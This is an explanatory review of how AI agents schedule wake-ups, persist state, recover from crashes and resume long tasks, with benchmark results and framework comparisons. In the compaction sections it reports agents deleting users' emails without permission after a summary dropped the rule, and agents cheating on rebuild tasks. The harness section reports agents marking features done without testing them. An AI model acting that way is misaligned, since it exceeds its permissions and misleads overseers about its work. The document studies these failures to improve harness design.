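Scores varied a great deal between runs of the same model with the same mechanism. Among the five strongest models on each task, this variation was larger than the effect of the model or the mechanism. On the hourly prices, GPT-5.6 luna averaged 68 with the sleep tool, with a standard deviation of 43 points. Jin and colleagues therefore decline to rank individual pairs of model and mechanism, and the last column of the table is best read as showing what is possible. Cron made results steadier on some tasks. On the hourly prices, the typical spread between runs was 28 points with sleep and 5 with cron.

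Much of the spread comes from habits that last for a whole run. In one daily-digest run, Claude Haiku 4.5 worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day. In the popularity task, agents tended to choose a sleep interval at the start and keep it throughout. Qwen3.7-plus scored 5.5 in one run where it woke every 12 hours, while runs with a six-hour interval scored 38. The task gives no credit for posts more than six hours old, so waking every 12 hours lost a large share of the possible points, however well the agent judged the posts.

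Agents can still fail when they wake on a regular schedule. One agent on the cron schedule decided to "wait until more comments are settled before notification" and missed its notifications. Another woke on time throughout its run but did nothing. To counter bad habits, Jin and colleagues ran three agents in parallel and, each day, accepted only the output of the one that had done best so far. This raised every score they tested in the popularity task, at about 1.6 times the cost, but did not reliably help with market news.

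The best argument for letting the model choose when to wake comes from Friday 6 March, when the US government was due to publish employment figures, which often move markets. GPT-5.6 terra, with only a sleep tool, slept until 13:40, issued its warning and caught a price move that began at 13:41. In a cron run, GPT-5.6 luna woke on the fixed schedule shortly after noon and predicted a move in the wrong direction. It could have added a wake-up for the employment figures but never added any. Jin and colleagues found foresight like terra's in only four of the repeated runs with the two GPT models, one with sleep and three with a watcher.

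*ReLiveGym* has no condition in which events wake the agent. The trading task has a feed that reports each trade, but the agent has to check it. The results therefore compare ways of checking and can't show how much better a notified agent would do. They also don't cover the strongest models, which were too expensive to run for simulated weeks.

### Remembering what to check

An agent that wakes on time still has to remember what it planned to do. Prospective memory is the psychological term for the ability to carry out an intention later, at the right moment. *PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) tests this ability over a simulated week of 80 steps. At each step, the agent does an everyday activity, such as making breakfast, and decides whether any of its 81 postponed tasks is due. Some tasks depend on the time and others on an event, and the agent can see some of the events only if it queries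 one of 11 hidden channels, such as the clock or email.

The score weighs correct actions (TP) against actions the agent took when they were not due (FP) and due actions it missed (FN):

Set-F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

An agent therefore gains nothing by doing everything at every step. Eight models averaged 60.0% with no help and 62.8% when they kept a running to-do list. They averaged 65.1% when they could turn on or off reminders to check the hidden channels every 30 or 60 simulated minutes. When the harness imposed the same reminders, the average was 57.8% at 30-minute intervals and 56.6% at 60-minute intervals. The imposed reminders led to more than twice as many wrong actions.

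This evidence comes from only one simulated week, though it looks like good support for the model's own judgement. Optional reminders had a higher average than the to-do list, but the order reverses without one small model, Qwen3-8B, which rose from 42.0% to 71.9% with optional reminders. The advantage over imposed reminders is more robust, since six of the eight models did better with optional reminders than with half-hourly ones, and seven did better than with hourly ones. PM-Bench also calls the model at every step of the day, so it tests when an agent chooses to look around but doesn't test whether it can choose when to wake.

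Checking more often was not enough to ensure success. A version with several cooperating agents made 1,661 queries, compared with 130 for the version with optional reminders, but scored only 45.2%. Even the best setup caught only about one in six of the tasks that depended on a hidden channel other than the clock. *TriggerBench* (2026) points to a related weakness. With 100,000 tokens of context, models still recalled a stored fact almost perfectly when asked, but their ability to act on it unprompted declined sharply.

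When many intentions compete for a limited number of checks, a much simpler program can decide among them. Di and colleagues trained a logistic regression, a basic statistical model, to score each possible check using only information the agent has beforehand. They trained one version on schedules calculated in hindsight, so it could save checks for later in the week. On PM-Bench, with only 10 or 21 checks allowed, this version scored about 2 to 2.6 points more than the best hand-made rule. The rules included checking at even intervals, concentrating on deadlines and checking less often after finding no change. When plenty of checks were allowed, planning ahead mattered little, and it was enough to judge whether each check would help at that moment.

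### Should the model own its schedule?

A model with only a sleep tool controls its schedule completely. Unlike a fixed timer, it can choose when to wake based on what it is waiting for, which is why the agent that slept until 13:40 did so well. In PM-Bench, reminders the model controlled also worked better than imposed ones. However, the same freedom let one agent sleep through three weeks of daily work, and led the agents in SentinelBench to make a paid model call every few seconds. These mistakes are opposites, so telling models to be more patient, or less, would not fix both.

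An agent also does not always need a large model to decide when to wake. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?*, trained a small network on records of desktop activity, linking each event to the files, applications and web pages involved. The network decides when an assistant should offer help, and takes 11 milliseconds per event. It ranked a moment that called for help above one that did not 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best language model trigger and 50% for chance. Adding the network improved the suggestions of all 14 language models tested, by 16.7 points on average.

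Timing accounted for less than half of that gain. When Liu and colleagues let the assistant respond to every event and changed nothing else, the average fell by only 3.2 points. Choosing which files and pages to show the model mattered more. The language model triggers were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and desktop help involves seconds rather than days. The study is good evidence for a first filter that uses little compute, but it doesn't show that a small network could judge whether to send a reminder after a colleague has been silent for two days.

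Splitting the work between the model and a separate monitor seems better than giving either full control. In *Long-term Task-oriented Agent*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) have the model write a time or an event to wait for, while the monitor checks the world at a fixed frequency and passes updates back. The model then decides whether to contact the user or stay silent. In simulated conversations about buying a car, finding a home or booking tickets, Claude Sonnet 4 handled 98% of simple cases correctly, but only 72% of cases where the user changed their mind partway and the model had to replace its old condition. A Qwen model that Shi and colleagues had trained on similar conversations handled 85% of these cases correctly.

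The harness could wake the invoice agent for each new comment or approval, and also once a day for a check that the model cannot cancel. At the illustrative prices, two notifications cost 40 cents and three daily checks add 60 cents. If a notification goes missing, the agent still finds the event within a day. The model could also add its own wake-ups, for example at 09:00 on Tuesday if the developer starts work then. A spending limit would stop it from adding one every ten seconds.

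A scheduled wake-up can also outlast the permission behind it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that an action someone authorised last week may no longer be allowed today. Suppose the invoice agent has approval to release its fix and schedules the release for Friday night, but the manager halts all releases on Friday afternoon. The timer will still go off, so it should start a run in which the agent checks whether it may still release the fix, rather than start the release directly.

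## How task state is stored across a gap

When the invoice agent goes idle at 16:20 on Monday, the model keeps nothing, and the machine the agent worked on may be gone by the evening. The Tuesday run can use only what the harness or the agent has put into lasting storage. Several things need to survive:

- **The transcript.** This holds the messages, tool calls and results of the first run, including the evidence that led the agent to the faulty code.
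- **The workspace.** Besides edited files and installed packages, it may include running processes, such as a test server that the agent started at 16:05.
- **The pending request.** The harness needs to know what the agent asked, where it asked and who may answer. An idle session alone doesn't show that a question is open. In Anthropic's hosted service, as Anthropic's *Session operations* explains, a session goes idle both when it needs input and when its work is complete.
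- **Promised later actions.** The agent may have planned to remind the developer on Wednesday. Wei, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *OfficeTown*, a simulation of office work, store such commitments apart from the conversation. Clearing a reminder there doesn't mark the promised work as complete.
- **Permissions and credentials.** An access token may expire overnight, and an approval may be valid for only a day. It is safer to store what the agent may do and until when, and to fetch a new token when it wakes.

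An agent can also leave progress notes for its next run, but these contain only what the model thought worth writing down.

### A snapshot of the whole machine

Saving the machine's entire state is the method that requires the least knowledge of the agent. The software freezes all the processes, writes memory to disk, saves the file system and shuts the machine down. When an event arrives, the software loads the snapshot, possibly on a different machine, and each process continues from the instruction where it stopped.

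*Planarian* (2026), a system for managing agent state, uses the existing tools CRIU to save running processes and ZFS to save files. ZFS copies a block of data only when it changes, so a new snapshot doesn't duplicate the whole disk. Planarian's process snapshots are also incremental, even after a restore.

With a snapshot, the test server from 16:05 would still be running on Tuesday, with the same data in memory. But if the server was connected to a database elsewhere, the database would probably have closed the connection overnight. A snapshot also doesn't record how the machine reached its current state. If the harness runs on another computer, the snapshot doesn't contain the transcript, so the harness has to save it separately.

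### Checkpoints of the harness's state

A harness can instead save only its own data, such as the messages so far, the values of its variables and the step it has reached. LangGraph, LangChain's framework for building agents, works this way. A developer writes the agent as a graph of steps called nodes, which might call the model or run the tools it requests. LangGraph runs one or more nodes at a time, then saves the resulting state to a database as a checkpoint, under an identifier for the task. To resume, a program supplies the identifier, and LangGraph loads the latest checkpoint. According to LangChain, if one of several parallel nodes fails, the results of the others are already stored, so those nodes don't need to run again.

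According to LangChain's *Durable execution*, a resumed agent starts again from the beginning of the node where it stopped, not from the same line of code. Suppose one node runs the tests, posts the question and waits for the answer. When the developer replies on Tuesday, the node starts over and runs the tests and posts the question again. To avoid this, the person building the agent has to wrap each of these operations in a "task", whose result LangGraph stores and reuses.

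LangGraph offers three settings for when to save. With "exit", it saves only when the run ends, fails or pauses for a person. That is enough for a planned gap, but a crash in the nineteenth minute of the first run would lose all the work done so far. With "sync", it saves before each new step starts, which is slower. With "async", it saves while the next step is running, with a small risk of losing the latest checkpoint in a crash. In LlamaIndex, another framework, developers have to arrange the saving themselves. According to LlamaIndex, a copy saved once survives a planned restart, but surviving a crash requires new copies as the run progresses.

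These checkpoints don't cover the agent's computer. *DeltaBox* (2026), which describes a faster way to snapshot agents' machines, notes that LangGraph saves the agent's logical state but can't undo what the agent's commands did to the operating system. The harness therefore has to save the files at the same moment as the checkpoint. Otherwise the transcript might record a successful fix while the restored file still contains the old code.

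### An event log and replay

The third method works out the current state from the session log, to which the harness only ever adds. If S<sub>0</sub> is the starting state, e<sub>n</sub> is the nth event and f is the rule for updating the state, then

S<sub>n</sub> = f(S<sub>n−1</sub>, e<sub>n</sub>)

Replay means starting from S<sub>0</sub> and applying all the recorded events in order. In the invoice task, a shortened log might look like this:

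| n | Recorded event | State after the event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A developer assigns the issue | Task open |
| 2 | The model asks to search the code for date handling | Search requested |
| 3 | The search returns one file | Likely fault located |
| 4 | The model asks to post a question about time zones | Question ready to post |
| 5 | The issue tracker confirms comment 812 | Waiting for a reply to comment 812 |

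A harness can also use the log to return an agent to an earlier point. In *L3M* (2026), a harness for agents that extend themselves, everything the model sees is produced by applying a rule to the log. To rewind the agent, the harness applies the rule only to the events up to the chosen point. It can then add new events to try a different approach from there.

Replaying a long history takes very little time compared with calling a model. *The OpenHands Software Agent SDK* (2025), which describes a toolkit for coding agents, reports measurements from 433 recorded conversations containing 39,870 events. Saving an event took a median of 0.2 milliseconds. Rebuilding the full state took a median of 4.1 milliseconds, and 18.9 milliseconds for the longest conversation, which had 358 events. A model call typically takes 1 to 30 seconds. The median conversation needed 380 kilobytes of storage.

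Durable execution applies replay to a running program. Temporal, which makes software for this, divides a program into a workflow, which sets the order of the steps, and activities, which handle anything involving the outside world. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Python SDK* uses a pizza order as an example. The workflow calls one activity to get the distance to the customer, waits 30 minutes, and calls another to send the bill.

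If the computer running the workflow crashes during the order, another one runs the code again from the start. When the code reaches the step that gets the distance, Temporal returns the result from the history instead of running the activity again. The 30-minute timer is also in the history, so the crash doesn't erase it. Once the code passes the last recorded event, Temporal carries out new requests as usual. An agent's promise to send a reminder in two days could survive a crash in the same way.

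Replay works only if the workflow code makes the same requests in the same order each time. Temporal gives the example of a program that breaks this rule by drawing a random number and waiting four hours if the number is 50 or more. In the original run, it draws 84 and starts a timer. During replay, it draws 14 and skips the timer, so its next request doesn't match the history and the replay can't continue.

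A language model causes the same difficulty, because it may answer the same prompt differently each time. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) notes that rounding differences in graphics chips can change a model's output even at the setting meant to remove randomness. Suppose the harness called the model again when it replayed event 2, and this time the model asked to search the customer database. The harness would then give the model event 3, the result of a search through the code, as though that answered the new request. The harness should therefore record each model output and read it back during replay, which also avoids paying for the same output twice. Temporal lists language model calls among the operations whose results are worth storing.

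If a crash interrupts the model mid-answer, there is no complete output to record, so the model has to generate a new answer. This is harmless as long as the harness hasn't acted on the partial one. OfficeTown, for example, recovers by rebuilding the context for the next turn and doesn't try to resume the interrupted turn.

### A crash between posting and recording

A log can't show whether an outside action succeeded if the harness crashes before recording the result. Suppose this happens as the invoice agent posts its question:

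| Time | What happens | Last entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 16:19:50 | The harness records the model's request to post the question | Request |
| 16:19:52 | The issue tracker publishes comment 812 | Request |
| 16:19:53 | The harness crashes before recording the confirmation | Request |
| 16:20:10 | A new harness replays the log, finds no result and sends the request again | Request |
| 16:20:12 | The tracker publishes comment 813, and the harness records it | Confirmation of comment 813 |

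The developer now sees the same question twice. If the reply goes under comment 812, an agent watching only comment 813 may keep waiting. If the repeated action were a payment instead of a comment, the customer would pay twice.

Temporal's *Activity Definition* describes the same kind of crash and warns that an activity may run more than once. Temporal guarantees only that the workflow's history will show the activity completing exactly once, so two comments can still appear on the issue.

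An idempotency key, a unique label that the harness attaches to a request, can prevent the duplicate. An operation is idempotent if repeating it has the same effect as performing it once. Temporal suggests building the key from the identifiers of the run and the activity, which stay the same when the harness retries. At 16:19:50 the harness would record a key such as "invoice-run1-step4" and send it with the comment. The tracker would store the key when it published comment 812. When the second request arrived at 16:20:10, the tracker would find the stored key and not create another comment. This works only if the service checks the key.

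The harness should create the key that identifies each action, because a model may write a new one after a restart. Zheng and colleagues tested this with Claude Code running a small open model, Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank that rejected repeated transfer numbers. They restored the agent to a checkpoint from just before a transfer it had already made. In all ten trials, the agent produced a different number and the bank accepted a second transfer. Ten trials without a restore produced no duplicates. A stronger model might have checked the account first, but a key from the harness protects against duplicates even if the model doesn't check. The harness also has to record the model's request before sending it. Otherwise the model may choose different steps after the restart, and the old key may no longer match the action.

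Some actions are safe to repeat without a key. Setting an issue's status to "in progress" a second time changes nothing, and neither does uploading a commit that the server already has. Actions that add something are riskier to repeat. Most payment processors accept keys, according to Temporal, but ordinary email has no such protection. Chat messages, web forms that an agent fills in through a browser, and commands that append data on a remote server often lack it too.

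For these, the harness or the agent should check whether the action already happened before trying again. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) contrasts a blind retry, which creates a duplicate, with reconciliation, in which the agent treats the result as unknown until the outside service provides evidence. The invoice agent could look for its own comment on the issue, or for a message in its sent-mail folder. If it finds no evidence either way, it has to risk a duplicate, risk leaving the action undone, or ask a person. The paper also compares several new recovery systems and concludes that none removes the need to reconcile actions that have already reached outside services.

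Frameworks differ in how much of this they handle, and their documentation isn't always reliable. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five of them with fixed programs that called no language model. The results for three were:

| Framework | Documentation on completed work | What Khan observed |
|---|---|---|
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | It does not run again | It ran again after a restore |
| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | Code before a wait may run again | It ran again, as documented |
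| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Stored results of completed tasks prevent repeats | It did not run again after a pause, but did after a forced crash |

A developer who tests only ordinary pauses in LangGraph could therefore miss the repeats that follow a crash.

Khan also had several processes resume the same paused LangGraph task at once, each with the same approval. In 36 of 40 configurations, every process performed the approved action. In the invoice task, two workers that received the manager's approval at the same moment could both release the fix. Khan prevents this by making each process claim the approval in a shared database before it does anything else. With this change, only one process proceeded each time, even when the processes ran on separate machines. The lock on each issue would have a similar effect if every worker used it. Khan's tests show that these failures can happen in particular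 versions, but not how often they happen in practice.

### Log, harness and sandbox in Managed Agents

Anthropic originally kept the session log, the harness and the agent's workspace in one container, an isolated environment that behaves like a separate computer. If the container failed, the session was lost. Failures were also hard to diagnose, because a bug in the harness, a network fault and a failed container all looked the same from outside. Engineers could have opened the container to investigate, but it often held users' data.

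Managed Agents now separates the session log, the harness and the sandbox. The session log is in durable storage, and the harness keeps nothing that has to survive a crash. The agent edits files and runs code in the sandbox, which the harness calls as a tool, passing a name and an input and getting text back.

While the harness works, it adds events to the session log with `emitEvent(id, event)`. If it crashes, a new harness starts with `wake(sessionId)`, fetches the log with `getSession(id)` and continues from the last event. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports the failure to Claude as a failed tool call. If Claude retries, the service can build a new sandbox from a standard recipe. The recipe can't recreate edits that existed only in the old sandbox, so the invoice agent should still upload its half-finished fix to a branch before it goes idle.

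The separation also helps with credentials. Anthropic keeps the tokens for many outside services in a vault that neither the harness nor the sandbox can read. When Claude calls one of them, a separate program fetches the token and makes the call, so the saved task doesn't need to contain a token that could expire during the gap. Anthropic handles code repositories differently, connecting the repository's token when it sets up the sandbox.

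Anthropic reports that the new design reduced the median time to the model's first token by roughly 60%, and the 95th percentile by over 90%. Previously, each session had to wait for its container to start, even if it never used it. Now the model can start as soon as the harness has read the log, and a container starts only when the agent needs it. This helps an agent that wakes to read a one-line answer. Anthropic gives no comparable figure for how many sessions survive a crash.

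Temporal also recovers from a log, but it reruns the developer's code and requires that code to make the same requests as before. A Managed Agents harness instead gives the model some or all of the recorded events, and the model chooses what to do next. Temporal's approach suits a process whose order a developer can set in advance, such as "fix, request approval, release", because the order is in the code and the model can't skip the approval by forgetting it.

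Temporal automatically retries a failed activity under rules the developer has set, whereas Managed Agents lets Claude decide what to do about a failed sandbox. An automatic retry is predictable, but it doesn't check whether the earlier attempt took effect unless the activity includes that check. Claude can look at the issue before posting again, but it may not do so. Either approach is acceptable for posting a comment, but a check written into the code seems safer for releasing the fix.

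The log can still be lost even when the parts are separate. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026), which proposes a competing design, notes that recovery in Managed Agents depends on a single operator's infrastructure, which can fail. Storing the log with a provider also has a privacy drawback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Managed Agents overview*, the service keeps the conversation, the sandbox's state and the outputs on its servers until the user deletes them, so it isn't available to customers whose agreements rule out data retention.

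### What waiting costs

The simplest way to preserve the workspace is to leave the machine running. At an illustrative price of 10 cents an hour, the invoice task's 71 hours and 20 minutes of idle time would cost $7.13, compared with 7 cents for its 40 active minutes. Shutting the machine down during the wait avoids most of the idle cost. Osmani describes systems in which a paused agent uses no computing power while a person decides, and resumes in under a second.

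Sandbox suppliers differ in what they keep across a gap. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* lists Daytona, whose sandboxes can pause and later resume with their full state. With another supplier, Tensorlake, the files survive, but the program that runs the agent's tools may exit after an idle limit and then has to restart. Tensorlake would be enough for the invoice agent if it can restart its test server in a few seconds, but a poor choice for an agent with hours of unsaved calculations in memory.

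By default, LangGraph keeps old checkpoints indefinitely, according to *Safe to Resume?* (2026). Because they accumulate, a company with many waiting tasks needs its own rule for deleting them. That rule shouldn't be based on age alone, since a task waiting for a slow approval may still need an old checkpoint.

The model also has to process the transcript again if the cached copy expires during a long gap. For the 100,000-token history priced earlier, this costs 22 cents instead of 1 cent. The harness could prevent this by sending a small request just before each expiry. If each use kept the copy for another hour, the gap between Monday and Tuesday would take 17 extra requests. Including the final reading, these would cost 18 cents, 4 cents less than letting the copy expire. Over the 53-hour wait for approval, the same method would cost 54 cents, more than twice the price of processing the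 transcript again.

In general, if a cached reading costs a, an uncached one costs b and the copy lasts L hours after each use, keeping it alive through a gap of g hours saves money only if

g < L(b − a)/a

approximately. At these prices the limit is 21 cache lifetimes. If the copy lasted only five minutes, the limit would be 1 hour and 45 minutes, and it would be cheaper to let the copy expire in both of the invoice task's gaps. The calculation also assumes that someone knows how long the gap will be. A harness that keeps the copy alive for a reply that never comes will go on paying until it reaches some limit.

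### What changes while the agent is idle

Even an intact transcript can mislead the model if the software around it has changed. *Updating AI Agents safely in production* (van Dongen and Guardiani, 2026) describes an agent that checks payments for fraud. Its tool gives a payment a risk score of 8 out of 10, which marks it as highly suspicious. Before the agent acts on the score, the company installs a new version whose scale runs from 0 to 100. When the agent resumes, the model sees the old score alongside the new description, reads it as 8 out of 100, and lets the payment through.

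Nothing crashes in this example. Replay alone would not catch the error, because the tool's name and recorded result still match and only the meaning of the number has changed. Van Dongen and Guardiani list other changes with similar effects, including new instructions, removed tools and a stricter approval policy that should invalidate an old approval.

Employees of Restate recommend keeping each version of an agent exactly as it was released, including its prompts, tool descriptions and model settings. They also recommend finishing each task on the version where it started and sending new tasks to the newest version. Restate sells software that does this, but the recommendation follows from the example and doesn't depend on the company's product.

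Pinning a task to a version also preserves that version's faults. If the company finds a dangerous bug in the release tool on Wednesday, an agent pinned on Monday will still use the faulty version on Thursday. Old versions also need security patches, and on some systems they take up computing resources. Van Dongen and Guardiani therefore let operators move a waiting task to a newer version, or cancel and restart it, as a deliberate step.

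Temporal supports both pinning and automatic upgrades, but acknowledges in *Announcing GA for Worker Versioning and Public Preview for Upgrade on Continue-as-New* that neither suits agents that sleep for weeks between interactions. Its newer option, described in *Upgrade on Continue-as-New*, keeps each stretch of a workflow on one version and lets the next stretch start on a newer one. The developer has to make sure the new version can read what the old one passes on. A sleeping workflow also doesn't detect an upgrade until it runs a step, so an operator may have to wake it with a message.

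In Managed Agents, the model and the main instructions stay fixed for the whole session. Users can change the tools while the session is idle, which is the kind of change that misled the fraud agent. The risk is smaller here because the tools change only when someone updates that particular session, not with an ordinary new release. Anyone who does this should also tell the model how to interpret the earlier results. The service builds sandboxes from configurations that have no version numbers, and Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* advises users who change them often to keep their own record of which one each session used.

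Moving a waiting task to a new model can also require changes to the harness. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish tasks too early as it approached the limit of its context window, so Anthropic made the harness clear the context and start afresh. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't do this, so the resets became unnecessary. If a company switches models during the 53-hour wait for approval, it should test the new model with the harness and with a transcript written by the old model before the Thursday run releases anything.

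## How an agent picks up the task again

On Thursday at 15:55, the manager's approval starts the invoice agent's third run. Even if the harness has restored the edited files, the transcript and the pending request correctly, the model still has to read them before it can use them.

Suppose also that Tuesday's fix looks odd. The shortest repair would have been to change the company's shared function for formatting dates, but the archive of old invoices uses the same function, and the accountant had asked the agent not to change invoices already sent. So the agent put a clumsy conversion in the template for new invoices instead. If a last check fails on Thursday because of that conversion, an agent that has only the files won't know why the conversion is there. It may move the conversion into the shared function to tidy the code, which would change the date on every old invoice.

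### Files without the reasons behind them

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much harder it is to take over work without its history. They had a Qwen model start 75 real programming tasks and interrupted it at up to three points, which were after its first edit, after its first test result, and after its first edit following a failed test. This produced 181 half-finished repositories. A second agent continued from each one with the original task description and either the files alone, the first agent's full record, free-form notes, or notes with fixed fields such as changed files, test evidence and open doubts.

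The table shows the median number of events (actions and tool results) that the second agent needed, and the share of tasks it solved.

| Second agent | Files only | Full record | Free-form notes | Fixed-field notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 99 events, 46.4% | 41 events, 52.5% | 53 events, 51.4% | 55 events, 50.8% |
| Gemma | 49 events, 42.5% | 21 events, 49.2% | 33 events, 44.2% | 39 events, 43.6% |
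| Devstral | 175 events, 34.3% | 73 events, 49.2% | 123 events, 43.6% | 125 events, 44.8% |

The history saved a lot of work but had less effect on success. For Qwen and Gemma, either kind of notes increased the number of solved tasks by so little that the gain could be due to chance. An agent can often recover what its predecessor knew by rereading code and rerunning tests. This took longest after a failed test, when the files don't show what failed or what the latest edit was meant to fix. In that situation, the Qwen successor needed a median of 122 events with files alone, and the Devstral successor needed 191.

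Every agent that took over in this experiment had the complete task description, which included every instruction it had to follow. The accountant's request, by contrast, arrived partway through and no test checks for it, so an agent could not recover it by rerunning the tests. These results therefore probably understate how much is lost when a task's instructions arrive over several days.

### Four routes back into the task

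The harness can prepare the model for Thursday in four ways:

| Route | What the model reads first | What may be missing on Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | Everything since Monday | Reasons the agent never wrote down |
| Compaction | A summary in place of the older text | The accountant's request, or the reason for the odd conversion |
| Fresh context with handoff notes | A short note and the current files | Whatever seemed unimportant on Tuesday |
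| Search of earlier sessions | The approval, plus whatever the model looks up | Anything the model doesn't think to look for |

The simplest way for an agent to resume a task is to reread the transcript, and for a task with 40 minutes of work this is probably the best way. Rereading has drawbacks in longer tasks, even when the whole transcript fits in the context window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes "context rot", in which models recall information less accurately as the context grows. An old transcript also contains beliefs that later turned out to be wrong, such as Monday's guesses about time zones, and the model has to work out which messages overrule others.

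In compaction, the harness has a model summarize the conversation, then continues from the summary. Claude Code's summaries keep design decisions, unsolved bugs and implementation details, and the harness adds the five files the agent opened most recently. Anthropic warns that aggressive compaction can remove details whose importance becomes clear only later. A milder version deletes only the output of old tool calls.

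A context reset goes further. The harness clears the entire context window and starts a new run from a handoff note written by the previous one. The new run has no old text filling its context, but it depends on the note. If the previous run writes the note on Tuesday, it has to choose what to include without knowing that the template will cause trouble on Thursday.

Searching avoids that early choice. In Managed Agents, the harness can fetch selected parts of the session log, such as the events just before an action, so it can still recover what compaction removes from the context window. But an agent that sees an obvious improvement to the template has little reason to search for objections to it. A short note such as "don't touch the shared date function, see the accountant's comment" would give it a reason to search, which is a good argument for combining notes with search.

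### What summaries leave out

*Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tracks what happens to a task's rules through repeated compaction. The agents had to rebuild a command-line program by running the original and reading its documentation. The first message contained three rules: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. At each compaction, the harness prompted the model to keep constraints that should persist.

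On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Each summary is based on the previous one, so a rule that has been left out doesn't return. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The two GPT models compacted very often in some settings, so the averages for late summaries may partly reflect which models were still compacting by then.

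The loss barely affected benchmark scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well whether the harness compacted early or late, because their code was on disk and they could reread it. Salle and colleagues conclude that most benchmarks make compaction look safer than it is, since the goal never changes and no user adds instructions partway through. They did see agents break the rules, but the cheating began before the first compaction, so it can't have started because compaction made the agents forget the rules.

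In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents break a rule after a summary drops it. Their experiment follows a reported incident from February 2026 in which OpenClaw deleted emails although its user had told it to confirm first. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, adding "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it into a summary, and a scripted message told the agent to continue.

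In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 of them. The compaction summary kept the rule against this in only 25 sessions. The agent broke the rule in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the other 75. When the user repeated the rule after compaction, the number of sessions with unauthorized deletions fell from 30 to 13. Keeping a rule in context therefore helps a great deal but doesn't guarantee that the agent follows it.

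How often summaries drop instructions depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues planted single instructions in long histories, many of them stitched together from separate conversations, and the summaries kept only 17% of the instructions on average. Salle and colleagues studied 269 instructions that users gave in 44 real coding sessions, and the next summary kept 81% of them. The second figure is probably a better guide to everyday coding work. In those sessions, summaries dropped 6% of the instructions about which features to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. The agent would probably still use the customer's time zone on Thursday, since the code also reflects that instruction. "Don't change old invoices" is an instruction about what to leave alone, a kind that summaries dropped about six times as often as instructions about features.

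Wang and colleagues' remedy is to store lasting instructions separately from the summary. A small model reads each user message and copies any such instructions to a list, which the harness attaches to every compacted context. The list kept over 90% of the planted instructions, and in multiple-choice tests the main model then chose the permitted action 93% to 96% of the time. This adds little computation because the small model skips the long tool outputs that make up most of an agent's history. A developer could also give the agent the list at the start of each run, however it resumes the task.

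Explicit instructions are easy to hand over because someone has already put them into words, but an agent also learns things nobody told it. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) built 56 small text games with hidden rules to measure how well such knowledge survives a handoff. In one game, two lamps display the settings that two dials need, and a wrong sequence of buttons ends the attempt. An agent with no information almost always fails, while one that receives a 300-character statement of the rules almost always succeeds, so a complete handoff note is possible.

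Liu compared one agent that played eight times and kept its whole history with a chain of eight agents that each played once and passed on a note of at most 300 characters. By the end, the chain performed about as well as the single agent had after four attempts. In a second version, each new agent received the full record of earlier games, and the chain did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm. In a third version, agents still played from a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could read the full record. The two stronger models then recovered 70% to 82% of the performance lost with ordinary notes, in the games where that loss was largest. For one of them, gpt-6.1-sol, these notes contained 47% of each game's rules on average, compared with 24% for ordinary notes.

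So most of the damage came from summarizing earlier summaries. Telling the writer to record evidence, or to keep a ledger of confirmed and rejected ideas, changed little. A rule that becomes visible only after several attempts is hard to discover from one attempt and a predecessor's guesses, but Liu found no loss in games that a model could learn within two attempts. It is therefore better to write each note from the stored session log than from the previous note. This matters little for the invoice task, which has only two handoffs, but much more for an agent that looks after the same system for months.

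### Anthropic's harness experiments

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* (November 2025) describes a harness for building whole applications over many sessions, each starting with an empty context window. ericfode's summary of the same name lists the failures that led to the design. Agents tried to build everything at once, ran out of context halfway and left broken code without an explanation. In later sessions, agents saw the progress so far and declared the project finished. They also marked features as complete without testing them from end to end.

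Anthropic split the work between two prompts. An "initializer" agent runs first to set up the project. According to the conference site AI Engineer, it turns a request such as "build a Slack clone" into a feature list, a progress file, a Git repository (which stores the code with its history) and a start-up script. Each feature has a flag showing whether it passes its tests. The feature list is in JSON, a strict data format, because Anthropic's models were less likely to overwrite it.

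In every later session, a coding agent reads the progress file and the Git history, works on one feature, commits its changes and updates the notes. Working on one feature at a time keeps it from attempting the whole application at once. The flags let it measure completion without relying on how finished the code looks, but they can be wrong if the tests behind them are unreliable.

In a second kind of early finish, Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work as it neared its context limit. In an account of its 2026 harness work, Anthropic explains that it chose resets over compaction because, after compaction, the same agent continued with a shortened history and could still act as though it were running out of space. The resets used extra tokens, added delay and required coordination. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer needed them, so Anthropic ran the whole build as one continuous session with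 automatic compaction.

The revised harness had three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification, a generator wrote the code in stages called sprints, and an evaluator clicked through the running application looking for faults. Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what would count as finished. They communicated through files, so the agreement remained available after a compaction.

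Anthropic compared this harness with a single agent by asking each to build a program for making retro video games. The harness cost more than 20 times as much, but an engineer could play the game it produced, while the single agent's game didn't respond to the controls. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic also removed the sprints, and the generator worked coherently for over two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. The evaluator still found missing features, including a working record button.

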